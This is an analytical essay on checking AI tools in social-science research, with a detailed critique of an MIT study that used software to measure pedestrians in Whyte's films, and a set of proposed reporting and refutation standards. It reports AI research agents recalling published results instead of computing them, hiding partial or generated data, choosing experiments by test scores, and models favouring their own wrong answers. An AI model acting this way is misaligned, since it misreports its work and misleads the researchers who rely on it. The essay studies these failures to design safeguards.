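POPPER's guarantee also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data they test, which is hard to ensure for a well-known subject. A language model was probably trained on many descriptions of the bystander effect and the Genovese murder, and on the 2019 headlines calling the effect a myth. It might code or explain new footage to fit those accounts.

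Models sometimes recall results instead of calculating them. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported the published finding about football referees without analysing the data. Of the three datasets, this was the one whose results were most likely to have been in the models' training data.

However, recalling a published result is different from miscoding a video. None of the studies of AI analysts tested whether a model codes bystanders differently because its training data described the bystander effect. That remains a conjecture, but it is plausible because many acts are ambiguous. A model might code a half-raised hand as an attempt to help when one person is watching and as a nervous gesture when twenty are. It could also be biased towards coding help in larger crowds if its training data included the headlines from 2019.

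A model's explanations of findings need separate scrutiny because it can produce fluent explanations for opposite results. It can attribute less help in crowds to diffusion of responsibility, or more help to the larger pool of possible helpers. A fluent explanation therefore adds no evidence for the result it explains.

Researchers can test for biased coding by hiding the size of the crowd from the model. They would crop or blur each clip to show only one bystander and the two people quarrelling, while separate software counts everyone else. The model would code the same bystanders once with the crowd visible and once with it hidden.

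Hiding the crowd also removes useful information, such as whether someone else has already stepped in, so careful human coders should code both versions too. Suppose that in large crowds the model codes 26% of bystanders as helping when it can't see the crowd and 20% when it can, while the human figures are 25% and 24%. Seeing the crowd lowers the model's figure by six points but the human figure by only one, so the missing information does not explain the other five points. The human coders may also know the textbook finding, so they should not know the purpose of the test.

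Digitally adding motionless onlookers to the background would be a more precise test. The bystander's behaviour would be identical in both versions, so a consistent change in the label would have to come from the crowd or from flaws in the editing. Adding parked cars to other copies would help to distinguish these two causes.

The agent that analyses the codes needs a different check. Researchers could shuffle the crowd sizes among the clips, which removes any real relation, and have many fresh agents analyse the data. If far more than 5% report a significant relation, the agents are searching for a result or repeating one they know. The researchers could then give other agents the same shuffled data with the columns renamed "x" and "y". This should remove most of the false findings caused by textbook knowledge, but not those caused by searching.

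Agents can do useful work even when some information is withheld from them. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce results from 48 social science papers using only the original data and a description of the methods. The agents largely recovered the published findings without seeing the papers, their code or their results. The models may have seen the papers in training, however, so footage recorded after training ended would make a cleaner test.

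## A full appraisal of the AI study of city squares

People coded the bystander footage, but software did most of the coding in a prominent recent study of street life. Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the social life of urban spaces through AI*, compared films that the urbanist William Whyte and his students shot in 1979–80 with films from 2008–10 of the same four places in New York, Boston and Philadelphia. The researchers reported that people walked 15% faster in the later films, lingered less and met one another less often. The MIT News announcement, *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*, used the present tense, although the newer films were at least 15 years old.

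### How the software coded the films

An earlier version, *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* (Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail. A detector called YOLO and a tracker called DeepSORT produced each pedestrian's path and speed. Fixed rules then turned the paths into behaviour:

- A person is lingering if he or she moves slower than 0.5 metres per second for more than five seconds. Everyone else is a walker, and the speed figures cover only walkers.
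- Two people are a group if they stay within 1.9 metres of each other for more than two seconds and either move in similar directions or both move slower than 0.5 metres per second.
- A group counts as an encounter if its members entered the scene alone at least five seconds before forming it.

The detector performed poorly on the old film until the researchers trained it further on 260 labelled images containing 4,792 pedestrians. This raised its precision, the share of detections that were real people, from 67% to 90%, and its sensitivity from 84% to 93%. To check the group rule, a researcher judged who was alone and who was with others in 80 random frames from each location. The software's classifications matched about 88% of those judgements.

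These scores are respectable, but they measure only how well the software finds people and groups in single frames. Measuring speed, lingering and encounters depends on following the same person over time, and the working paper's main text reports no human check of any of these measures. A later project from the same MIT laboratory shows why such a check matters. In *Pedestrian Trajectory Dataset of Public European Squares*, Wolff, Perry and colleagues (2026) report that their detector had a precision of 94% and a sensitivity of 93%. But when they compared a sample of tracks with the video, 56.5% of the 131 tracks of moving people were complete, and none of the 51 tracks of people sitting or standing were.

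That project used a different tracker, so its error rates don't apply to the study of Whyte's films. The same kind of error could still affect that study, because a broken track turns one long stay into several short ones. If tracks broke more often in the later films, lingering would seem to decline even if behaviour hadn't changed.

The rules also have a measurement validity problem. The working paper lists the Bryant Park site in New York as a crosswalk, so a pedestrian who waits six seconds for the lights counts as lingering. Two strangers can count as an encounter if they arrive separately and wait side by side, or if they sit down near each other on the steps of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't tell strangers from acquaintances or friendly meetings from confrontations. Dezeen's *MIT finds people walking faster and lingering less in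 public space* describes the encounters as people who "interacted with those around them".

### Checking the headline figures

The average walking speed rose by 13%, not 15%, from 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second. The median rose by nearly 16%, from 1.22 to 1.41. The working paper also gives averages for two individual sites, which rose by 13% on Chestnut Street in Philadelphia (from 1.33 to 1.50) and by 10% at the museum (from 1.20 to 1.32).

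The figures for lingering differ much more.

| Description of the decline | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Down 14 percent | Introduction to the working paper; MIT News; Dezeen |
| From 43% to 26% of people | Results in the working paper; Dezeen |
| Halved at all locations | Abstracts of both versions |

A fall from 43% to 26% is a drop of 17 percentage points, or 40% of the starting share. That matches neither of the other descriptions, yet the published abstract repeats that lingering "halved across all locations".

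One site may account for most of the fall in lingering. At Downtown Crossing, a shopping district in Boston, the share of people lingering fell from 54% to 14%. If the overall figure weights the four sites equally, Downtown Crossing accounts for 10 of the 17 percentage points, and the average for the other three sites fell from about 39% to 30%. That is a decline of about a quarter, so lingering can't have halved at every one of them. The researchers don't state the weights, but the reported walking speeds fit equal weighting better than weighting by length of film.

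The 43% is also easy to misread, because it is a share of the people in an average frame, not of the people who visited. Suppose 90 people cross a square in 15 seconds each and ten stay for five minutes. Those ten are 10% of the visitors, but they account for 3,000 of the 4,350 seconds spent in view, so they make up 69% of the people in an average frame.

Encounters fell from 5.5% to 2% of the people entering a site. This is weaker as a separate finding than it looks, because people also left sooner. The share still in view after 20 seconds fell from 20% to 8%. Encounters fell by 64% and stays of more than 20 seconds by 60%, as one would expect if people who stayed were about as likely to meet someone as before. Fewer encounters could also have shortened stays, since meeting a friend is a reason to stay.

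### Thousands of pedestrians in eight recordings

The study used 638 minutes of film (Dezeen reported 638 hours), with one recording for each site and period.

| Site | Earlier film | Later film |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant Park | 10 April 1980, 13:17, 101 minutes | 5 December 2008, 14:19, 77 minutes |
| Chestnut Street | 30 August 1979, 10:30, 31 minutes | 19 May 2010, 8:33, 202 minutes |
| Downtown Crossing | 28 September 1979, 9:50, 43 minutes | 21 May 2010, 11:57, 63 minutes |
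| Metropolitan Museum steps | 2 June 1979, 12:00, 85 minutes | 8 August 2010, 12:01, 36 minutes |

The films show thousands of pedestrians, but everyone in a recording shares the same weather, hour and street. If the outcomes of people in one recording have a correlation of 0.05, then by the formula for clips from the same night, the recording gives no more information than 20 independent pedestrians would, however many people it contains. The real correlation can't be estimated from these films, because a single recording per site and period doesn't show how much a place varies from day to day.

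The sample for judging whether these places changed is really four pairs of recordings. All four pairs changed in the same direction on speed, lingering and encounters. If each pair were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would agree by chance one time in eight.

The size of the change is better evidence than the agreement, at least for speed. Suppose a site's average speed varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. The average change over four independent pairs then has a 95% margin of

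1.96 × σ × √2 / √4 ≈ 1.39σ

The observed rise of 0.16 metres per second is larger than this margin unless σ is above about 0.115, or 9% of the average speed in the earlier films. That would be a lot of variation between two ordinary days at the same hour, so chance alone is not a very plausible explanation.

But the recordings also differ in ways that could bias the results in one direction. The later Bryant Park film dates from December, when cold weather gives people a reason to hurry. The later Chestnut Street film begins at 8:33, when many people are on their way to work, while the earlier one begins at 10:30. If the camera ran without long breaks, the later film also covers the half-hour from 10:30, so the researchers could compare the same half-hour in both films. They did well to match each site's films by weekday or weekend and to analyse only the area that both cameras could see.

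Camera position is harder to deal with. Whyte's team filmed from windows and rooftops, and the later team from a pole about five metres high. To calculate speeds, researchers must convert pixels into metres and frames into seconds, and an error of 13% in either conversion could produce the whole increase in speed. Wolff and colleagues found that their conversion from pixels to metres misplaced landmarks by an average of 0.3 metres in one square and 2.6 metres in another, where the errors grew with distance from the camera. Converting frames into seconds also needs care with the old films, because Whyte often used time-lapse.

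Random jitter in people's measured positions is a less likely culprit. It would make speeds look more varied, and the standard deviation of speed did rise, from 0.32 to 0.40. But jitter large enough to cause that whole rise would add only about

(0.40² − 0.32²) / (2 × 1.25) ≈ 0.02 metres per second

to the average, an eighth of the reported change.

Salazar-Miranda and colleagues compared their earlier speeds with 80 walking trips from a 1977 travel survey. The survey's median of 1.24 metres per second is close to the median in the films, but its average of 1.34 is about halfway between the two film averages. The increase from that average to 2010 would be only 5%. People reported their own times and distances in the survey, so it is a weak test either way. *Effect of birdsongs and traffic noise on pedestrian walking speed during different seasons* gives some outside support for the direction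 of the change, citing other research suggesting that walking speeds in large cities may be rising.

### The hand-coded study of the same places

Ten years earlier, in *Change in the social life of urban public spaces*, Hampton, Goulet and Albanesius (2015) had compared the same four places and reached a more positive conclusion, which Keith Hampton summarised for the London School of Economics as people being "less alone, and more together in public". Hampton, an author of both studies, had digitised Whyte's films and shot the new ones with his students. For the 2015 study, coders spent about 2,000 hours on 9,173 still frames, taken every 15 seconds. They coded 143,593 people by gender and by whether they were in company, lingering or using a phone. Pairs of coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90 in training.

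| Site | Alone, by hand | Company, by software | Lingering, by hand | Lingering, by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant Park | 72% to 66% | Pairs up 15 points | 2.4% to 3.4% | Down |
| Chestnut Street | 66% to 74% | Alone 79% in both periods | 3.3% to 5.0% | Down |
| Downtown Crossing | 69% to 53% | Pairs down 10 points | 4.5% to 2.9% | 54% to 14% |
| Museum steps | 32% to 24% | Alone 48% in both periods | 4.5% to 7.1% | Down |

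The studies agree that more people had company at Bryant Park and that a smaller share lingered at Downtown Crossing. Hampton and colleagues suspect that the removal of some benches caused the drop in lingering. The studies disagree about whether lingering rose or fell at the other three sites, and about company at Downtown Crossing, where the coders found far fewer people alone and the software found fewer pairs.

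The fall in encounters doesn't contradict the 2015 study. Its coders recorded whether people were in company, and most of those who were may have arrived together. Friends could visit a place together more often than in 1980 while fewer people met there.

### How far the coding rules explain the conflict

The coders counted people as lingering only if they were in the same area in two consecutive frames, 15 seconds apart. Salazar-Miranda and colleagues point out that this stricter rule produces a lower share of lingerers. The rule helps explain why the coders' figures are so much lower, but not why they rose. A longer threshold could reverse the trend if brief pauses became rarer and long stays more common, but the researchers still found a decline when they tried longer thresholds on their own data.

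The two studies also express lingering differently, since the software's figure depends on how long people stay. Hampton and colleagues report the share of people who lingered and the average length of a stay. If their table counts each lingerer once, multiplying that share by the average stay gives the average lingering time per person counted.

| Site | 1979–80 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant Park | 2.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
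| Chestnut Street | 1.9 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Downtown Crossing | 3.6 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Museum steps | 10.4 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

Converting the hand-coded results to time therefore makes them conflict more with the software's results, which fell at all four sites. The hand-coded results now rise at all four, including Downtown Crossing, where fewer people lingered but the average stay grew from 80 to 210 seconds.

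The disagreement over whether people were alone or in groups is also too large for ordinary coding errors to explain. The coders found that the share of people alone at Downtown Crossing fell from 69% to 53%. If the software misjudged 12% of people who were alone and 12% of people in groups in both periods, it would still show a fall, from about 65% to 52%. It would show a rise only if its error rates differed between the two periods or the two studies used different film.

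The coders worked from more than 38 hours of film and the software from less than 11, although the software could have processed more with little extra effort. For the museum steps in 1979, the coders used 510 minutes and the software used 85. The location of one site is also unclear, because Hampton and colleagues place the Bryant Park camera at 42nd Street and the working paper places it at 45th. This may be a simple slip, but if the cameras were three blocks apart, they filmed different places.

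The coding rules can therefore explain much of the gap in the level of lingering, but probably not the opposite trends. Differences in footage and errors in tracking are more likely causes. To separate the two, researchers could use the 2,000 hours of hand coding as a validation sample, running the software on the same film once with the five-second rule and once with the 15-second rule. If the software's results then matched the coders', the choice of footage would be the likely cause of the conflict. If the software still found a decline, researchers would need to check the tracking more closely.

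Nobody seems to have published such a comparison or a critique of the 2025 study. The working paper cites the 2015 study to support its finding that most pedestrians were alone, but its main text doesn't mention that the coders found more lingering at three of the four sites. An author of both studies would be well placed to explain the difference.

### Causes and generality

Salazar-Miranda and colleagues deserve credit for stating their rules precisely and testing several of them. They varied the time thresholds for lingering, groups and encounters, and the declines in lingering and encounters remained. They also warn that studying four sites limits how far the results generalise, and that the changes could come from land use or the character of a place as well as from people's behaviour. Opportunity Now's *Study says* reports that Salazar-Miranda said video alone cannot explain why behaviour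 changed.

Other statements go beyond what the films show. The published paper says the trend suggests "a growing perception of city streets as corridors for movement", but the software measured positions and speeds, not perceptions. MIT News adds mobile phones and coffee shops as possible explanations. These are reasonable guesses, but so much changed in 30 years that confounding is unavoidable when comparing only two points in time.

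The income explanation shows how easily a theory can fit such data. The working paper suggests that higher wages make people hurry, because their time is worth more, and that safer and more attractive streets make them stay. One of these ideas would have fit whether people hurried or stayed. On Chestnut Street, lower local earnings implied slower walking, but the street's role as a route between destinations implied faster walking. People walked faster there than at any other site in both periods.

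Hampton and colleagues chose these four places partly because the archive held plenty of usable film of them, and Whyte's team had its own reasons for filming there. This selection doesn't bias a comparison of the same places over time, but it gives no reason to expect the same change elsewhere, though Dezeen describes the change as pervasive across American cities.

The later European project is better designed to measure ordinary variation. Wolff and colleagues filmed 39 squares, each on a weekday morning, noon and evening and at noon on a Saturday, and filmed four of them again in different seasons. They published data and code from the 391 recordings, which could show how much walking and lingering vary between hours and days, but not how they have changed since 1980.

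The American films support, at most, a conclusion about one recording from 1979–80 and one from 2008–10 at each of four busy places in New York, Boston and Philadelphia. In the later recordings, software measured people walking roughly 10% to 15% faster and found a smaller share of the people in view standing still or moving slowly.

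## Standards for automated social-science tools

Readers can check the city-squares study closely because its researchers published their coding rules and another team had already coded the same places by hand. Most AI-extracted findings probably won't have a second study for comparison, so several groups have proposed rules for what researchers should publish and what tests a result should pass before anyone relies on it.

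### Attempts to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak, whose two agents drew opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression, want every claim from an agent's analysis of existing data to come with serious attempts to refute it. The agent should look for ways that confounding, selection, measurement error or an arbitrary choice could have produced the result, and run the checks most likely to expose them. Journals would require a runnable copy of the analysis, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak would treat the claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

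One argument about these tools starts from a difference between software and science. An agent can run a program it has written, and each failure rules out a bad version. Analysing a fixed dataset provides no such correction, so repeated analyses mostly add further plausible explanations. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their own claims, but every extra check took time that could have gone into the next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce these checks just as easily.

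For the claim that larger crowds make people more willing to help, an agent could redo the count using only the bystanders present at the first threatening gesture, which would exclude onlookers who arrived after someone had helped. It could also try a negative control, an outcome that crowd size cannot have affected, such as whether the two parties were drunk when they arrived. If drunkenness varies with crowd size, the busy scenes differ from the quiet ones in other ways. These checks would catch reverse causation and some confounding, but no check on saved clips would reveal quarrels whose footage operators had deleted.

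An agent can follow this rule badly by running ten weak checks and reporting that the claim passed them all. For example, adjusting for a label that misses 40% of the friends in a crowd is a weak check, because a false result would probably pass it. Reviewers should ask how likely the claim was to fail each check if it were wrong.

### Logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether reviewers need more than the finished paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write them up. The systems had to work out the hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that remembered results would not help.

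Both systems sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own, and the resulting papers did not always disclose it. Both also let test results influence which experiment they reported. In one trial, the researchers reversed the test scores of five candidate projects, so that the project with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that project 49% of the time, having never chosen it before the reversal. The equivalent in a study of street film would be letting an agent look at the holdout clips to choose its definition of a crowd.

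Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to look for four kinds of problem, with 200 cases for each. Half of the cases contained the problem.

| Problem | Found from the paper alone | False alarms | Found with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
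| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. Its flags would still need checking, because if one project in ten had a given problem, the rates in the bottom row imply that only about 22% of the flags would be correct.

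The researchers inserted some of the problems by hand, and all the projects concerned machine learning. The auditor was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better, but even a better auditor could not find discarded analyses in a paper that doesn't mention them. The case for requiring logs is strongest for selective reporting, where logs doubled the detection rate and hardly increased false alarms.

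### The REFORMS and TARGET checklists

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which are grouped into eight sections. Researchers who use it state which population their claim covers, where the data came from and why the data represent that population. They also explain how they kept related cases from appearing in both the training and the test data, and name contexts in which they don't expect the finding to hold.

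These REFORMS items would catch an agent that put clips from the same night in both its search data and its holdout. They would also have required the city-squares study to include an explicit argument for extending its findings from four places to city streets in general. They would be less useful for judging whether crowds make help more likely, because REFORMS excludes traditional explanatory modelling and has no item on confounding.

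Confounding is central to the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for observational studies that imitate a randomised trial. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to describe each part of their target trial and how they imitated it with their data. They also ask researchers to list the confounders they adjusted for and report how far the result depends on their assumptions. One item requires follow-up to start when a case enters its comparison group. A reviewer who applied this item to the crowd claim would notice that the crowd count included people who arrived after someone had helped.

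TARGET covers trials that assign treatments to individuals, but everyone at a quarrel is exposed to the same crowd. Researchers can treat each incident as the individual when they are asking whether anyone helps. Claims about each bystander would need a version of TARGET for trials that assign treatments to whole groups.

A complete report can still describe a bad study. Cashin and colleagues note that they did not design TARGET to assess quality or risk of bias. Completeness is also a weaker sign of care when software can produce it. In *Agentic T-STROBE*, Xue (2026) built an older checklist for observational research into an agent's workflow. The resulting protocols scored 98.3% for completeness, compared with 68.3% for 300 published studies. An agent could fill in every line on confounding for the crowd study without any data on who was friends with whom.

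### Deciding what a concept means

Neither checklist settles what a word like "help" should mean. Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues, in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, argue that this is a particular difficulty for automated social science because many social-science concepts have several defensible measures. Socioeconomic status, for example, can be measured as a person's income, a family's income, or a combination of income, wealth, education and occupation. The choice depends on a theory of what the concept is, so an agent that uses whichever measure is in the dataset makes a theoretical decision without defending it.

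In one proposal, one agent sets out competing definitions and another records every prompt, tool call and change to the analysis, while people make the final decisions. Nobody has systematically built or evaluated such agents for social science.

In bystander research, the first idea would mean analysing the clips under more than one definition of help. The three-city study excluded aggressive interventions, while the Copenhagen study included them. If larger crowds are associated with more help under one definition and less under the other, the report should give both results. The same rule would prevent a company from selling a "respect" score, like the one in the Virginia Beach police software, without disclosing how the score is calculated.

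### How well agents reproduce published results

Agents can already test whether a paper explains its methods clearly. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues gave agents the data from 48 papers, the methods as extracted by another model, and the results tables with the numbers removed. The agents did not have the original code.

Across seven combinations of model and agent software, between 78% and 91% of the reproduced coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With the best combination, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These figures leave out the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about 18% on average. People had already confirmed that all 48 papers were fully reproducible, so a random sample would probably be harder to reproduce.

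Kohler and colleagues used an AI model to trace the discrepancies and found that the largest share came from the papers, which left out details or contradicted the original code. For example, one paper did not explain how its data recorded political parties, so one agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrat, while another correctly chose 200. Agents' own mistakes were the second-largest source, though a fairly small one for the strongest agents. Missing data also caused many failures.

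Repeated runs usually gave similar grades for whole tables, but about half of the individual coefficients changed between runs by more than the original margin of error. A failed reproduction may therefore be due to an unclear paper, an agent's mistake or chance variation between runs, and telling these apart takes several runs.

### Why a reproduced number is not a validated claim

If another agent repeats the 100,000-clip analysis and gets the same odds ratio, a typing error or an altered table is unlikely. But the repeat doesn't test whether the software detected help correctly, whether operators saved a fair sample of quarrels or whether friends explain the association. In the earlier example where friends produced an odds ratio of 2.6 and crowds had no effect, every correct reproduction would give 2.6.

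In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured what consistency checks miss. A program compared each report with its results file and the log of the analysis. It flagged all 49 reports in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in all three. An AI auditor from a different company flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21 of them. In the city-squares study, a consistency check could have caught the three conflicting figures for the decline in lingering, but not any tracking errors that had produced a wrong figure.

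Researchers distinguish three checks on a result: reproducing it from the same data, testing whether it holds under other reasonable analyses, and replicating it with new data. Weech reports in *Research-grade AI* (2026) that a large project tested 143 social science papers and reproduced 74% at least approximately and 54% precisely. Another part of the project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims with new evidence and replicated 151 (55%). In a third part, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues conclude that nobody should simply assume that a result from a single analysis would hold under alternative ones.

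Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication, at typical sample sizes, often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Replicating a crowd pattern in a second city would be useful evidence, but it would not establish how people behave in general.

### Checking footage that nobody can publish

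Privacy rules often prevent researchers from publishing film of identifiable people. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing a synthetic imitation of private data. This works fairly well for a table of numbers, because outsiders can run the code on it. But they could not use synthetic footage of a street quarrel to check whether the software recognises acts of help in the real film.

The three-city researchers released their codes without the film, which lets others check the statistics, but the hardest errors to find often come earlier. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that independent teams checking 64 psychology articles could fully reproduce 58% of them from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. For footage, the raw data are the film and the final dataset is the table of codes, so outsiders who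 see only the codes cannot check how the film was coded, which is the most doubtful step.

A shared codebook makes it easier to examine how a team coded behaviour. It should contain the rules, the ambiguous cases and how the team decided them, ideally with short scenes played by actors. Researchers can test the codebook by giving it to coders who have never spoken to the original team. If the new coders agree with one another much less than the original ones did, part of the definition was taught in the team's training and is missing from the codebook.

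Secure access would let approved outsiders watch the film on computers that prevent copying, or send their own software to the archive and receive only the totals. Someone other than the original team should decide who gets access, because researchers often don't keep promises to share data on request. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had made that promise. For 93% of the papers, the data were not shared.

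The strongest check is independent recoding, in which an outside group codes a random sample of clips without seeing the original labels, after the researchers have finalized their results. If the group recodes 200 clips and disagrees with the original labels on 20, the disagreement rate in the whole archive is probably between 7% and 15%. At three minutes each, the clips would take ten hours to watch once, which is manageable for most projects. Comparing disagreement rates for small and large crowds would require enough clips of each.

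Weech warns that a company may withdraw a commercial model, after which nobody could repeat work done with it. The archive can avoid this problem by using a model it can download and keep, which can also run where the film is stored.

### Are the standards too demanding?

Human researchers often miss these standards too. The reproduction rates are modest, and Weech reports that her organisation could trace only 42% of more than 5,000 preregistered economics hypotheses to public results eight or nine years later. The three-city bystander study would not meet all of these standards either, because a second person checked only 24 of its clips and nobody measured which quarrels the operators had failed to save.

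The standards should apply to both human researchers and automated tools. Undisclosed searching through possible analyses is a bigger problem with agents because they work so quickly. Requiring logs adds little work for an agent, which can save every prompt and command automatically, while a person would have to keep notes. Providing secure access to the data and recoding it take about the same amount of work whoever did the original coding.

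Strict rules could also discourage exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which concerns studies that use AI agents as participants, argues that the aim is to make the research process visible, so that readers can tell a planned test from an undisclosed search. Kapoor and colleagues also see value in starting from data and looking for questions, as long as authors explain that they did so. Under such rules, an agent may search an archive freely if its results are presented as hypotheses. But a hypothesis is usually harder to publish than a finding, so careful teams would lose out to careless ones unless journals held everyone to the same rule.

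Better models will probably solve part of the problem. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, cite a benchmark of statistical tasks in economics on which agents produced correct results 79% of the time, and 97% when they could run and revise their code. Checks for programming mistakes may soon matter much less. But a better model can't recover a clip that nobody saved or detect a friendship that the footage doesn't show.

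### Can models check one another?

Fa and Culjak's proposal would be weak if the agent that attempts the refutation tends to miss the same errors as the agent that made the claim. Some evidence suggests it might. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general.

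Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that a Claude model had written, then had several models review them. When the same model reviewed a document twice, 52% of the errors found by either review were found by both. When two different models each reviewed it, the overlap was 37% to 46%. Two reviews by the original model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's ability than from its being different from the original model.

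Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites research finding that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Dong's experiments, eight readings by an outside auditor caught only 30% of the faulty programs that had already passed some tests, and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct programs. A second model is worth using, but if it finds no problems, that is much weaker evidence than a recoding by people or a test on new footage.

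### Automation as an oracle and as a cheap checker

In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) objects to the idea that AI removes human bias from research. Crockett, a psychologist whose laboratory uses machine learning, and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri call this idea an "illusion of objectivity". Language models reflect the views of their engineers and of the people represented in their training data, but their output can look neutral. Companies do not disclose their models' training data, and they change the models for commercial reasons. Researchers may also come to favour the questions that the tools can answer and mistake these for all the questions worth asking.

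Crockett recommends open models, tools built for specific tasks, continued support for ethnographic research and disclosure of industry funding. The argument is strongest for coding and for choosing questions. If every team used the same model to recognise help, their findings might agree because they shared the model's errors.

Others see agents as a way to do checks that people rarely have time for. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, argues that critics can no longer dispute the benefits of agents, and that a good analysis requires reasonable decisions, code that carries them out and documentation that makes this easy to check. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI workflow on 4,452 sets of published data and code, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or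 their appendices. By comparison, the psychology project needed 67 teams for 64 articles. The flags need follow-up, since it isn't clear from the total how many would change a conclusion. The paper discloses that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, the kind of tie that Crockett wants researchers to disclose.

An automated audit meant to verify research can also produce claims that nobody can verify. In *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Kelkar (2026) describes an anonymous post about errors that AI agents reported in research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The post included no data or code, so nobody could check the audit.

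These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a checker can be useful without being objective. The system that Dong tested counts a finding as verified only if ordinary code can reproduce it, and treats a model's opinion as a point to investigate. If an agent finds that a table doesn't match its data, anyone can confirm this without trusting the agent. The agent's judgement that a raised palm meant help can't be confirmed this way, so Crockett's warning fully applies to it.

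### A graded standard

A tool needs more evidence for a stronger claim. Every claim should come with the code, the full log, the codebook and a record of how many hypotheses and analyses the agent tried. The table lists the further requirements.

| Claim | What the tool must show | A serious attempt to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A precise target quantity; a random validation sample, with errors estimated separately for each group; a count of the recordings lost at each stage | Outsiders recode a random sample without seeing the labels |
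| Predictive | The descriptive evidence; accuracy on later film from other places, used once; only inputs available before the outcome | Test whether a simple rule, such as the time of night, predicts equally well |
| Causal | The descriptive evidence; an experiment, or a target trial set beside its imitation, with measured confounders and an estimate of how strong a hidden one would have to be | Recount the crowd before anyone helps; try a negative control |
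| General | The evidence for the claim that researchers want to extend; independent studies in places that differ in relevant ways; named limits | Look for a setting where the claim should hold and test it there |

A causal claim doesn't have to meet the predictive requirements. A randomised experiment can establish that crowds affect helping even if crowd size poorly predicts the outcome of any one quarrel. A general claim may extend a descriptive, predictive or causal claim, so a pattern that recurs in ten cities can still be only a description.

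### The 100,000-clip claim, line by line

Suppose the software finds somebody helping in 76% of 50,000 clips with four bystanders and 86% of 50,000 clips with twelve. People then code 500 random clips of each kind. They find that with four bystanders, the software reports help that did not happen in 5% of the clips and misses help in 2%. With twelve, the figures are 10% and 2%. The corrected rates are therefore 73% and 78%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points either way.

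| Evidence available | Strongest claim that it allows |
|---|---|
| The software's labels | Software reported help in 76% of the saved clips with four bystanders and 86% of those with twelve |
| A validation sample for each crowd size | Somebody helped in about 73% of the saved clips with four bystanders and 78% of those with twelve |
| A random check of which quarrels operators saved | Somebody helped more often in quarrels with twelve bystanders on these streets, if the gap survives correction |
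| A successful test on later film from other streets | Knowing that twelve people are present instead of four improves forecasts of whether somebody will help |
| An experiment, or a convincing imitation of one | Adding eight strangers to a city-centre quarrel makes it more likely that somebody will try to calm it within a minute |
| Independent studies in varied cities | Adding strangers has this effect in city centres of the kinds studied |

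Each line depends on whether someone has run the new test and on what the result was. If the gap disappeared after researchers accounted for friends, they could keep the claim about forecasts but not the causal one. If the pattern did not hold in a city with different drinking habits, the general claim would have to exclude such places.

These sentences describe whether anyone helps, so none of them supports the original claim that larger crowds make people more willing to help. To make that claim, researchers would have to show that the rate at which individuals help, measured before anyone has stepped in, rises with crowd size. The finding would also have to meet the causal and general requirements.
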